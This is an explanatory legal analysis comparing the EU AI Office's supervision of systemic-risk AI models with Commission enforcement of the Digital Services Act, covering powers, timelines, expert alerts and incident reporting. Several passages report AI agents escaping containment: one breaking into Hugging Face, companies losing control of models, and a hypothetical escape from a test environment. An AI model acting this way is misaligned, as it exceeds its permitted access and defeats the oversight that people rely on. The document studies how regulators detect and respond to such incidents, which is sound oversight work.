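# AI Office supervision of systemic-risk AI models compared with enforcement of the Digital Services Act

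## The two laws and the Commission's role in each

The European Commission, the European Union's executive body, enforces two laws that set special duties for the largest technology companies. The *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, covers online platforms and search engines. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers artificial intelligence, and one of its chapters covers the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Both laws use "systemic risk" for the harms that the largest companies must look for and reduce, and make the Commission, rather than a national regulator, responsible for checking that the companies comply.

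The Commission has run DSA cases since 2023. Its powers to enforce the AI Act against model developers date only from 2 August 2026, so the DSA cases are the closest available guide to how it may treat the developers of the most capable AI models. Their usefulness as a guide depends on whether the two laws work alike at the points where a case can slow down or fail.

### What the laws ask of the largest companies

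The heaviest DSA duties fall on very large online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives the threshold as 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platforms must publish their user numbers at least every six months, and the Commission then designates each service that passes the threshold. Designated services include Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search.

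At least once a year, a designated company must assess the systemic risks that arise from the design and use of its service (Article 34). It must then take reasonable and effective measures to reduce them (Article 35) and pay for an independent audit (Article 37). PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, a trade-press explainer, distinguishes a single illegal post, which is a matter for moderators, from the systemic risk created when a recommender system, an advertising auction and an interface together spread such posts at scale.

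The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models based on how capable the model is. A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. Its provider, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name, must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, called systemic-risk models, have four further duties under Article 55. They must test the model, including by deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

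Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the current text, shows how a model is classified as posing systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. At the same time, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative.

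The two laws use "systemic risk" to mean rather different things. The DSA does not define the term, but Article 34 lists four groups of harm: the spread of illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; damage to civic debate, elections and public security; and effects on matters such as public health, minors and gender-based violence. The AI Act's definition, in Article 3, ties the risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to harm that can spread at scale through the products built on them. A platform with few users has no systemic-risk duties under the DSA, however dangerous its design, but a model with few users can still fall under Article 55 of the AI Act because the presumption of systemic risk depends on training computation.

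Both laws apply to companies based outside the EU. The AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, and a provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before doing so. The DSA covers any service offered to people in the EU.

### Why the Commission enforces both

EU regulations usually leave enforcement to national authorities. Under Article 56 of the DSA, the member state where a company has its main establishment (its home state) has exclusive power to supervise it, except for the largest services. For those services, the Commission alone enforces the systemic-risk duties in Section 5 of Chapter III. The Commission and the home state both have powers to enforce the other DSA duties, such as the rules on handling reports of illegal content, but the home state may act only where the Commission has not opened proceedings for the same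 infringement.

Meta, Google, TikTok and X all have their main EU establishment in Ireland. Under the EU's data protection law, the Irish authority leads the supervision of all four because Ireland is their home state. Without the exceptions, the DSA would have put one national regulator in charge of most systemic-risk cases in Europe.

Article 65 allows the Commission to investigate a very large platform before formally opening a case. It may do so on its own initiative or at the request of a Digital Services Coordinator, the authority each member state appoints to apply the DSA nationally. Kurzy.cz's *Digital Services Act (Questions and Answers)*, which reproduces what appears to be the Commission's own explanation of the law, compares these powers with the Commission's powers in antitrust cases.

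Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" Chapter V, which covers general-purpose models, so powers are not shared as some are under the DSA. National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, cannot bring Chapter V cases against model providers, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers where their own work requires it. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, justify this arrangement by the need to concentrate scarce expertise at EU level. Member states keep a consultative role through the European AI Board, where each has a representative. The AI Office must inform the Board of the measures it takes and consult it before testing a model.

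Article 88 also requires the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office. Article 3 defines the Office as a function of the Commission, and provides that every reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so the Office is not a separate agency. The Commission therefore decides any fine on a model provider, regardless of which staff prepared it.

The same Commission department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), includes the AI Office and runs the DSA cases. The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a group of researchers in the Commission's science service, provides technical help with the DSA cases.

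The teams enforcing the two laws work in the same department but do not automatically share evidence. According to recital 32 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, DSA officials may ask the AI Office for its opinion on a risk assessment, but the authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. A recital guides how a law is interpreted and is not binding by itself, but this one gives a company a good argument against using evidence from a DSA case in an AI Act case. Under the same recital, the authorities should take account of fines already imposed for the same conduct, so that the total remains proportionate.

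### The July 2026 amendment: AI systems and AI models

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained software. An AI system is the product that a person or business uses, typically a model with an interface, instructions, filters and sometimes access to other tools. One model may run inside systems made by thousands of companies.

National authorities supervise most AI systems. Before July 2026 the AI Office already had powers over a system whose developer had also built the model inside it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 rewrote Article 75 to make the Office's competence exclusive and to widen it. The AI Office alone now supervises:

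- systems that run on a general-purpose model where the same company, or another company in the same corporate group, developed both;
- systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, or that themselves qualify as one.

The condition about who built the model applies only to the first group. The AI Office would supervise a hiring tool inside LinkedIn, a designated platform, even if the tool ran on an unrelated company's model.

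National authorities still supervise four groups of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model: systems related to products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices; systems in critical infrastructure; certain systems of law enforcement bodies, border authorities and financial institutions; and systems for the administration of justice. CADE's short summary of the change, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, presents these exceptions as limits on the AI Office's competence as a whole. But Article 75 applies them only to systems whose developer also built the model, so they do not remove a system inside a very large platform from the AI Office's supervision.

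The AI Office's competence covers the provider of the system. It covers a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system in its work, only if the deployer belongs to the same group as the provider. A bank that uses a model developer's chatbot still answers to its national authority for how it uses the chatbot. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's competence, it can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office then has four months to announce that it will act or explain why it will not. Article 88 also allows national authorities to make requests about models, but sets no deadline for an answer.

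Both laws apply to Google Search, where Google uses its own Gemini models to write answers in the results. The Gemini model falls under Chapter V of the AI Act and Article 88. The answer feature is an AI system inside a designated search engine, so Article 75 applies to it. The search service itself must meet the DSA's duties on systemic risk. The Commission enforces all three sets of rules, with different powers in each. For the answer feature, recital 32 makes the DSA's risk assessment and audit the starting point, but the AI Office can still pursue breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

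The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives the same start date for the new competence over systems and its "enforcement toolkit", which is partly why the two powers are easy to confuse.

The AI Office has stronger powers over AI systems than over models, and its powers over systems are much closer to those in the DSA. Under the new Articles 75a to 75d, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its rooms. They can also order a company to preserve documents. The Office can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day until a company complies. It can make a company's promises legally binding, and reopen the case if the facts change, the company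 breaks those promises or the information behind the decision proves false. The DSA contains the same three grounds for reopening a case, in nearly the same words.

The articles on models provide for requests for information, technical tests, orders and fines, but not for inspections of a developer's offices or daily penalties. The AI Office can therefore put more pressure on a company as the maker of a chatbot than as the developer of the model inside it. It is unsettled whether the Office can use its powers over the chatbot to help with a case about the model. Article 75a restricts the use of information gathered about systems to "the purpose of this Regulation", and the rules on models are part of that regulation. On this wording, documents from an inspection over a chatbot could be used in a case about its model. A company would probably contest that, since legislators chose not to give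 the Commission inspection powers over models.

### The steps of a case

The table follows a case against a very large platform or a model provider from first suspicion to court. The AI Act column covers only models.

| Step | What happens | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | The Commission learns of a possible breach or risk | Article 65 | Articles 89 and 90; incident reports under Article 55 |
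| Information | It demands documents and answers | Articles 67 and 68 | Article 91 |
| Testing | It examines the service or the model itself | Articles 69 and 72 | Article 92 |
| Opening | It formally starts proceedings | Article 66 | No separate article; Article 101(6) provides for procedural rules |
| Findings | It sends its provisional view and the company replies | Articles 73 and 79 | Article 101(2), before a fine |
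| Order | It requires the company to change something | Articles 70 and 73 | Article 93 |
| Fine | It imposes a financial penalty | Articles 74 and 76 | Article 101 |
| Court | The company challenges the decision | Article 81 | Article 101(5) for fines; the EU treaties for other decisions |

A case may skip rows or follow a different order. Under the DSA, the Commission often demands information well before it opens proceedings, and it can order interim measures (urgent steps to prevent serious harm) before it has established a breach. The AI Act has no counterpart to DSA Article 66, so its articles on models do not require the Commission to open proceedings formally before it requests documents, tests a model or orders a change. Article 101(6) of the AI Act instead requires the Commission to set out the procedure for fines in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation.

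Much of the difference comes from the existing law that legislators drew on. The DSA's sequence of opening, preliminary findings, decision and fine follows EU antitrust procedure. The AI Act took a good deal from product-safety law, which aims to get dangerous products off the market quickly. The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model comes from there, as does a model provider's general right to be heard, which Article 94 borrows from the EU's regulation on market surveillance of products. The rules on fines in Article 101 look more like the DSA's, but the ceiling is lower, at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, compared with 6 percent of turnover under the DSA.

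Either kind of case can also end early through commitments, which are promises that the Commission makes legally binding instead of taking further action. Under DSA Article 71, a platform can offer them at any point in the proceedings, for any alleged breach. Article 93 of the AI Act is narrower. It lets a provider of a systemic-risk model offer measures to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, a formal conversation that the AI Office may hold before it orders anything.

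A company can challenge a Commission decision in the EU courts in Luxembourg. The General Court hears the case first, and the Court of Justice takes appeals on points of law. The judges may cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but they can only review whether an order to change or withdraw a product was lawful and annul it if it was not.

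## When the AI Office's powers began, and which models they reach

The AI Act has been law since 1 August 2024, but its rules on general-purpose models took effect in stages. Providers had duties for a year before the Commission could enforce them, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. In December 2026, the Commission can therefore enforce the rules for one model but not for an equally capable one that reached the EU market a few weeks earlier.

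### Duties first, powers a year later

Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the general date on which the Act applies, with earlier or later dates for some parts. Chapter V, which contains the duties of model providers, started on 2 August 2025. The chapter on penalties started on the same day, except for Article 101, which covers fines for model providers, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act* notes. The powers to demand information, test a model and order changes are in Section 5 of Chapter IX, which has no early date, so they began with the fines on 2 August 2026. A provider that ignored its duties in autumn 2025 was breaking the law, but the Commission could not yet fine it. The *Article 101* page at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for the fines, without applying the exception.

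The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the Commission could take classification decisions from 2 August 2025, because the rules on classifying models are part of Chapter V. It could designate a model as posing systemic risk, or reject a provider's argument that its model was an exception. During the first year it could therefore put a model in the class with the heaviest duties, but could not punish the provider for neglecting them.

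Article 111(3) sets a later deadline for older models, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* reproduces its current text. Providers of models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025" must take the necessary steps to comply by 2 August 2027. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, whether as a download or through an API. The worldwide launch date is irrelevant, so a model that launched in the United States in July 2025 and reached the EU that September gets no extra time.

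The European Union's July 2026 amendment postponed large parts of the Act but moved none of these dates. It rewrote Article 111(2), on older high-risk AI systems (those in sensitive uses such as recruitment), and added a paragraph on older systems that generate text, images or sound. It also changed the dates in Article 113 for certain prohibited practices and for high-risk systems, but did not change Article 111(3) or the point in Article 113 that covers Chapter V. Lawmakers justified the delay for high-risk systems by the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities. That reasoning fits models poorly, because model providers could already follow a code of practice and the AI Office supervises them directly. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, also concluded in August 2026 that these dates had not moved.

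### The year of dialogue

Between August 2025 and August 2026 the AI Office could ask companies for information but could not compel them to provide it. According to the European Commission's Q&A *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office received information from providers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the relevant companies had signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for meeting the Act's duties. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and says Meta refused to sign.

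The Commission promised leniency for that year. In its *General FAQ*, it wrote that it would not treat signatories as having broken the code if they failed to carry out all of it immediately, and would assume that they were acting in good faith. In its guidelines of July 2025, it invited providers who expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. It also promised particular consideration to companies that had never released a systemic-risk model, and took into account that outside testers of models were still few and used inconsistent methods. But the Commission did not suspend the duties. It expected companies to notify it by 16 August if, on 2 August 2025, they were already training a systemic-risk model that they planned to release in the EU.

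Lawmakers' reasons for leaving this gap are less clear, and Articles 111 and 113 give none. Recital 179 of the Act attributes the early duties to the rapid pace of progress in general-purpose models, but does not explain why the fines came later. Lawmakers may have brought the duties forward and left the powers on the Act's ordinary timetable, but this is at most a partial explanation, because the explicit exception for Article 101 must have been deliberate. The Commission's explanation is that providers might not manage to put every measure in place immediately. The Office also needed time. In July 2025 the Commission still had to adopt detailed rules on how it would test models and impose fines, and the guidelines appeared only two weeks before the duties began.

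On the same question-and-answer page, the Commission says that its dialogues with providers will continue after August 2026 and, if anything, intensify. It calls them "a first tool of choice", but the Office may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. A Commission official told Soares that the Office wants to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers.

Researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's president before the powers began, urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Counted from 2 August, that period ends between early November 2026 and early February 2027. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, suggests a middle course in which the Office sends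 formal information requests to every signatory of the code, as a routine check rather than a sign of suspicion.

Routine formal requests would have a practical advantage over further dialogue, because a provider risks a fine for giving a misleading answer to a formal request but not for giving one in a voluntary conversation. In dialogue, though, engineers may explain a weakness more freely because their lawyers do not have to approve every sentence. How well dialogue works depends on whether companies believe that evasive answers will lead to a formal request.

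### Three models in December 2026

The provider of a model released in the EU in June 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to meet its duties under Chapter V. So in December 2026 the Commission cannot fine it for missing documentation, an inadequate risk assessment or a missing training-data summary. Even in 2027 the Commission will not expect the provider to retrain the model, or make it unlearn material, to undo past actions where that is impossible, but the provider must disclose and justify such gaps.

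The extra time covers the model but not the products built on it. If the same company built a chatbot on the June 2025 model, the AI Office supervises that chatbot under Article 75. Since 2 August 2026 the chatbot has had to tell users they are dealing with AI. From 2 December 2026 a system that was already on the market must also mark its output in a machine-readable way. Enforcement of the bans on harmful practices, such as manipulative systems, also began in August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Those bans apply to systems of any age.

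It is also unclear whether the 2027 date exempts the model from every power in Chapter IX. Article 111(3) postpones the provider's duties but does not mention the Commission's powers, some of which depend on the danger a model poses rather than on a breach. According to Christoph, the AI Office can test a model after the scientific panel, its body of independent experts, issues a qualified alert about systemic risk, and it can demand measures up to a recall when it finds a serious systemic risk. The Commission could argue that it can already use these powers on an older model. The provider could reply that the European Commission (2025), in its own answers to common questions, wrote that the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to these models. The provider has the better argument against a request to check its paperwork, because its duty to produce that paperwork has not yet begun. Its position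 would be weaker if the Office had evidence that the model was helping people attack hospitals.

**A model released in November 2025.** The provider's duties applied without a grace period, although nobody could enforce them for a year. If the model was above the 10^25 threshold, the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission had probably passed well before the release. This is because companies plan their computing before training starts, and the guidelines expect them to estimate the total before the main training run. The systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model passes the threshold, and a provider that argues for an exception must comply while the Commission considers the argument.

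In December 2026 the Commission can use all its powers on this model, including fines. Suppose the provider never published the required summary of its training content. The breach began in November 2025 and has continued through the four months since the powers started. The Commission can fine the provider for at least those four months.

If someone modifies an older model in 2026, whether the 2027 date still applies depends on who modifies it. The guidelines count a model as starting with its large pre-training run, the first and broadest stage of training, which gives it its general capabilities. Any later changes by the original developer, however extensive, belong to the same model. If the developer of the June 2025 model trains it for several more months and releases a much more capable version in 2026, it can still claim the 2027 date. Only a model from a new pre-training run would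 lose that date.

That is a generous reading, and a developer could use it to keep launching products from an old base model. The wording of Article 111 gives the reading some support. Paragraph 2 ends the extra time for high-risk systems when their design changes significantly, but paragraph 3, on models, contains no such condition. The purpose of the Act weighs against the reading, because the Act aims its heaviest duties at the most capable models, and those duties would miss a model that became one of them in 2026. The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, and the Commission can revise them.

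Under the guidelines, a different company that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. The company must then document its own changes and the new training data, and notify the Commission if the original had the most advanced capabilities. If the modification stays below the threshold, the company has no duties as a model provider, and the original developer keeps its 2027 date.

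Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* sets out two simple cases. If the original and modified models both reached the market before 2 August 2025, both have until 2027 to comply. If both came later, neither gets extra time. The harder case is an original from before that date with a modified version from 2026. The modifier is the provider of a model that first reached the market in 2026, so the more natural reading is that its duties apply at once and that the Commission can enforce them in December 2026.

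### Whether the Commission can fine conduct from the first year

The training summary in the second case was still missing in August 2026. Breaches that ended before then are harder cases. A provider might have published its summary six months late, in May 2026, or reported a serious incident weeks late. The Commission wrote in its guidelines that from 2 August 2026 it would enforce with fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This wording covers continuing breaches, but it is unclear whether it covers finished ones.

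The first argument for fining breaches that ended before enforcement began is that the duties were already binding from August 2025. The guidelines state that the lack of enforcement in the first year did not affect them. Article 101 was enacted in 2024, so companies knew that the conduct was unlawful and how large a fine could be. The article allows a fine where a provider "infringed" the rules intentionally or negligently, and sets no cut-off date. If the Commission could never punish these breaches, a duty that a company performs once, such as reporting an incident, would have carried no sanction for a year.

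Providers would first cite Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids a heavier penalty than the one applicable when the offence took place. Article 101 did not apply during the first year, so on this view there was no applicable penalty. Lawmakers made the rest of the penalties chapter apply from August 2025 but delayed this article, and the delay achieves little if the Commission can fine the same conduct afterwards. Signatories of the code could add that the Commission had told them it would presume good faith.

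EU antitrust law gives the Commission some support. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a cartel case, the Court of Justice let it apply stricter fining guidelines to earlier conduct because companies could have foreseen the change. But the Commission already had the power to fine those companies when they broke the law. It had no such power over model providers in the first year, so the providers' argument looks stronger for breaches that ended before 2 August 2026.

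In July 2026, Soares reports, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. If Article 55 required the provider to report this to the AI Office, it had to do so without undue delay, which probably meant before the Office gained the power to fine on 2 August. No authority has found that OpenAI breached this duty. A provider that reported late, but still in July, could probably not be fined for the delay, while one that had sent nothing by 2 August would be in continuing breach.

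For continuing breaches, it remains unsettled whether the first year increases the fine. Duration is one of the factors the Commission must consider under Article 101, but a provider could accept a fine for the period since August 2026 and contest counting the earlier months. The Commission's power to ask about the first year is easier to justify, because documents from 2025 can show whether a provider complies now, and a false answer given today is a new breach.

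### How the Digital Services Act started

The DSA's steps came in the opposite order. It entered into force on 16 November 2022, and the Commission's powers over the largest platforms applied from that day, before any company had duties for it to enforce. The Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April 2023. Their duties began four months after they received the decision, in late August 2023, and the Commission could send binding information requests from the day those duties began.

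| | DSA: largest platforms | AI Act: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Law enters into force | 16 November 2022 | 1 August 2024 |
| Commission can investigate and fine | 16 November 2022 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties begin | Late August 2023 for the first group | 2 August 2025 |
| Services or models already on the market | Same four months as any other | 2 August 2027 |

The DSA also had no equivalent of Article 111(3). Facebook had operated for almost twenty years by 2023 and received the same four months to comply as any other designated service. Exempting existing services would have made little sense, since nearly all the services lawmakers had in mind were already running. AI developers replace their models much more often, so the exemption covers fewer models as companies retire older ones, unless they keep building on old pre-training runs.

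These differences affect any comparison of speed. December 2026 is the seventeenth month of the AI Act's duties for models, but only the fifth month of the AI Office's powers. Counting from the start of the powers is fairer for judging formal enforcement, although the AI Office has had a year of dialogues to learn about the companies, which the DSA teams did not have. Under the DSA, the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, in December 2023, less than four months after the duties began. Christoph points out that none of the early proceedings led to a fine within the first year.

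## How a suspected problem reaches the Commission: expert alerts, complaints and incident reports

The AI Office needs a reason to look at a particular model before it can use its new powers on it. Its staff can find one themselves, for instance in a company's published safety tests or in the news, and the AI Act also gives outsiders several ways to report a problem to the Office. The most formal is the qualified alert, a reasoned warning from the scientific panel's 60 independent experts.

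### The qualified alert, step by step

Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The second ground could cover a model that used less computation than the 10^25 threshold but matches the most capable models. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) notes that such an alert can lead the Commission to designate the model. "Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard of proof, but the first ground requires a concrete risk, so a general warning that models are getting better at hacking would probably not be enough.

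Under Article 90(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the alert must name the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. The panel may add anything else it considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. The alert does not have to include test results or internal company documents.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the procedure for expert alerts. Members of the expert panel may start preparing an alert at any time without asking the AI Office. Issuing it requires a simple majority of all the panel's members (31 of 60), not just of those voting. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against, unless the panel's own rules treat silence as consent, which the regulation allows. The panel then sends the alert through a secure interface.

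The Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers to demand information, test the model or order changes. If it decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. A rapporteur (the panel member who leads a piece of work) and two other members then advise the Commission on the measure. If the Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

An alert can stall in two ways. The Office may ask the panel for more information, and the two weeks do not start until that information arrives. The regulation does not limit how often the Office may ask. The Office may also close a complete alert, since Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help or the panel's request for company documents, but not when it closes an alert.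 The panel cannot appeal a closure.

The Office can send a company questions without an alert, so an alert mainly forces the Office to make a decision by a deadline.

### No public alert by December 2026

Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on expert alerts to monitor models during the year before its enforcement powers began. But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that period.

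As of December 2026, no qualified alert has been made public. The European Commission's accounts of two November meetings, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) and *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mention none. However, the Board discussed recent AI incidents, and the Office briefed the panel on its first enforcement actions.

This is weak evidence that the panel has issued no alert, because the Commission might not publish one. The implementing regulation requires publication of the panel's "opinions or recommendations", except where they would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests. Warning the Office about risks is one of the panel's listed tasks, so an alert could count as an opinion. However, the list of documents to publish does not mention alerts, which the regulation covers in a separate chapter that provides for secure transmission.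 An alert about a model's ability to help attackers would probably fall at least partly under the exceptions. Members have also signed confidentiality declarations, so the panel could issue an alert and the Office could close it without the public knowing.

The panel has already influenced a case without a publicly known alert. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about incidents in which companies lost control of their models. It then contributed questions to the Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. As long as the Office takes up members' concerns in this way, they have little reason to collect the 31 votes needed for an alert.

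### The panel's members and the lead scientific adviser

Most panel members are academics, and the rest work for public-sector bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Their expertise ranges from cyberattacks to measuring the computation used in training. At least four-fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country may have more than three members.

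Members serve renewable two-year terms, during which they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that others could reasonably see as compromising them, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The Commission publishes these declarations and can dismiss members who break the rules. Past employment at an AI company does not disqualify anyone. A rule against it would have excluded many of the people who know how these companies test their models.

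The panel is less independent of the Commission than of the companies. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide its secretariat, and the Commission appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The Commission also pays members only for tasks the Office has requested, so they are not paid for preparing alerts on their own initiative.

The lead scientific adviser works for the Office itself. According to Euronews (2025), the job advertisement described a role leading the scientific approach to general-purpose AI across the Office's work, with a focus on testing models alongside its safety unit. The post was still vacant in December 2025, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). By the time enforcement began, the European Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verification,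 the mathematical checking of how automated systems behave.

Abate was also one of the 60 experts, and the Commission's list still included him in November 2026. If the list is up to date, he can vote on alerts to the Office he advises. The regulation requires members to be independent of AI providers but has no specific rule on ties to the Office.

### Complaints, whistleblowers and incident reports

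The table compares the panel's alerts with the other routes and with the closest equivalents under the DSA.

| AI Act route | Who uses it | What it covers | Closest DSA route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | Risks and classification of models | Request from a national coordinator (Article 65) |
| Downstream complaint (Article 89) | Companies that build AI systems on a model | Breaches by the model's provider | User complaint to a national coordinator (Article 53) |
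| General complaint (Article 85) | Anyone | AI systems the Office supervises | User complaint to a national coordinator (Article 53) |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Models and AI systems the Office supervises | The Commission's DSA whistleblower tool |
| Incident report (Article 55) | Providers of systemic-risk models, who must report | Serious incidents | None; yearly risk assessments and audits |

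A company that builds its product on someone else's model can complain to the Commission if it suspects that the model's provider has broken the AI Act. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the company must show that it qualifies, give its reasons and sign the form, and can attach evidence. These companies are well placed to notice missing documentation, since the provider must give it to them, but they know much less about how the provider assesses risks such as a biological attack. Because complainants have to identify themselves, a small company may hesitate to accuse a supplier whose model its product needs to run.

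Guidance from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that anyone can use the general complaint tool, including consumers and public interest groups. The tool covers only AI systems, so a user can complain that a chatbot hides that it is a machine, but not that the developer neglected its duties for the model inside it. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that complainants must give their names so that the Office can check whether they are entitled to complain.

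Only the whistleblower tool allows anonymous reports. The Commission launched it at the end of November 2025, eight months before its enforcement powers began. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A secure inbox lets the Office ask them follow-up questions without learning who they are. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's protection against retaliation to people who report breaches, but a researcher in San Francisco would find it hard to enforce that protection against an American employer. Anonymity is probably the better safeguard for staff outside the EU.

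These three routes leave a gap for outside researchers. Suppose a university researcher finds that a released model gives dangerous help with a pathogen. She doesn't work with the provider or build products on the model, and she cannot use the general tool to complain about a model provider's duties. She can write to the Office, but her letter has no formal status under the Act. Her best route may be to persuade members of the panel to take up her findings. If three members ask, the chair may arrange a hearing to gather evidence from outsiders.

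Incident reporting under Article 55 is the only route that companies must use, and their reports must also cover possible corrective measures. Article 3, in Osborne Clarke's text of the Act, defines a serious incident only for AI systems. The system must have directly or indirectly caused death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 uses the same term for models without adapting it. If an AI agent escapes from a test environment and engineers stop it before it does any damage, the event does not fit the definition.

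A company could also argue that the reporting duty does not cover an escape during an internal test of an unreleased model, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market. The Commission's guidelines weigh against this argument, because under them the systemic-risk duties can begin during training. The argument would also be weaker if the test involved a released model as well.

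The code of practice sets more precise deadlines for companies that have signed it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and up to 15 days for other serious harm. Even so, in its autumn requests the Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about "all instances in which models breached containment". It may have been checking reports it already held, but the question suggests it did not believe it had a complete list.

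### How the DSA's routes differ

The DSA's closest equivalent to an alert is a request from a national authority, the Digital Services Coordinator. A coordinator can ask the Commission to assess a very large platform that it suspects of neglecting its systemic-risk duties, or of breaking other rules systematically and with serious effects on users in the coordinator's country. The request must include a point of contact, the facts and the reasons, much as an alert must. The Commission does not have to act on the request either, and Article 65 sets no deadline for its decision. But a coordinator can make a request without persuading 30 colleagues, and it has staff who handle complaints every day.

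Platform users and organisations that represent them complain to their own country's coordinator, which may pass the complaint to the coordinator in the platform's home state. Civil society groups also send evidence directly to the Commission. In 2024 consumer organisations complained about Temu, a Chinese shopping platform, and the Commission cited their complaint when it requested information from the company a few weeks later. When the Commission opened a case against TikTok over Romania's presidential election that year, it relied partly on declassified Romanian intelligence reports and on studies by outside groups.

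Outsiders can detect problems on a platform because much of the harm is visible to them. They can buy an unsafe toy or count the videos that promote a candidate. Article 40 of the DSA also gives approved researchers a right to non-public data for studying systemic risks. The AI Act gives people who study models no such right. A model's most dangerous abilities may show up only when experts test it for weeks, often with its safeguards switched off.

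### What the panel can do without access to a model

The panel's expertise fills part of this gap. Its members can tell whether a company's published test results support its safety claims, and recognise when several small incidents point to the same weakness. Coordinators and consumer groups rarely have staff who can do this. Alerts also come from people outside both the company and the Office's management, so it would be awkward for the Office if it closed one that later proved right.

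The panel cannot demand evidence from a company itself. It must ask the Commission to do so, through a rapporteur who has the support of a third of the members, or 20 of the 60. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete request to decide. Since the Commission appoints rapporteurs, it controls both who can ask for evidence and whether the company receives the request. This is a weakness if the panel wants to warn about something the Office would prefer to leave alone.

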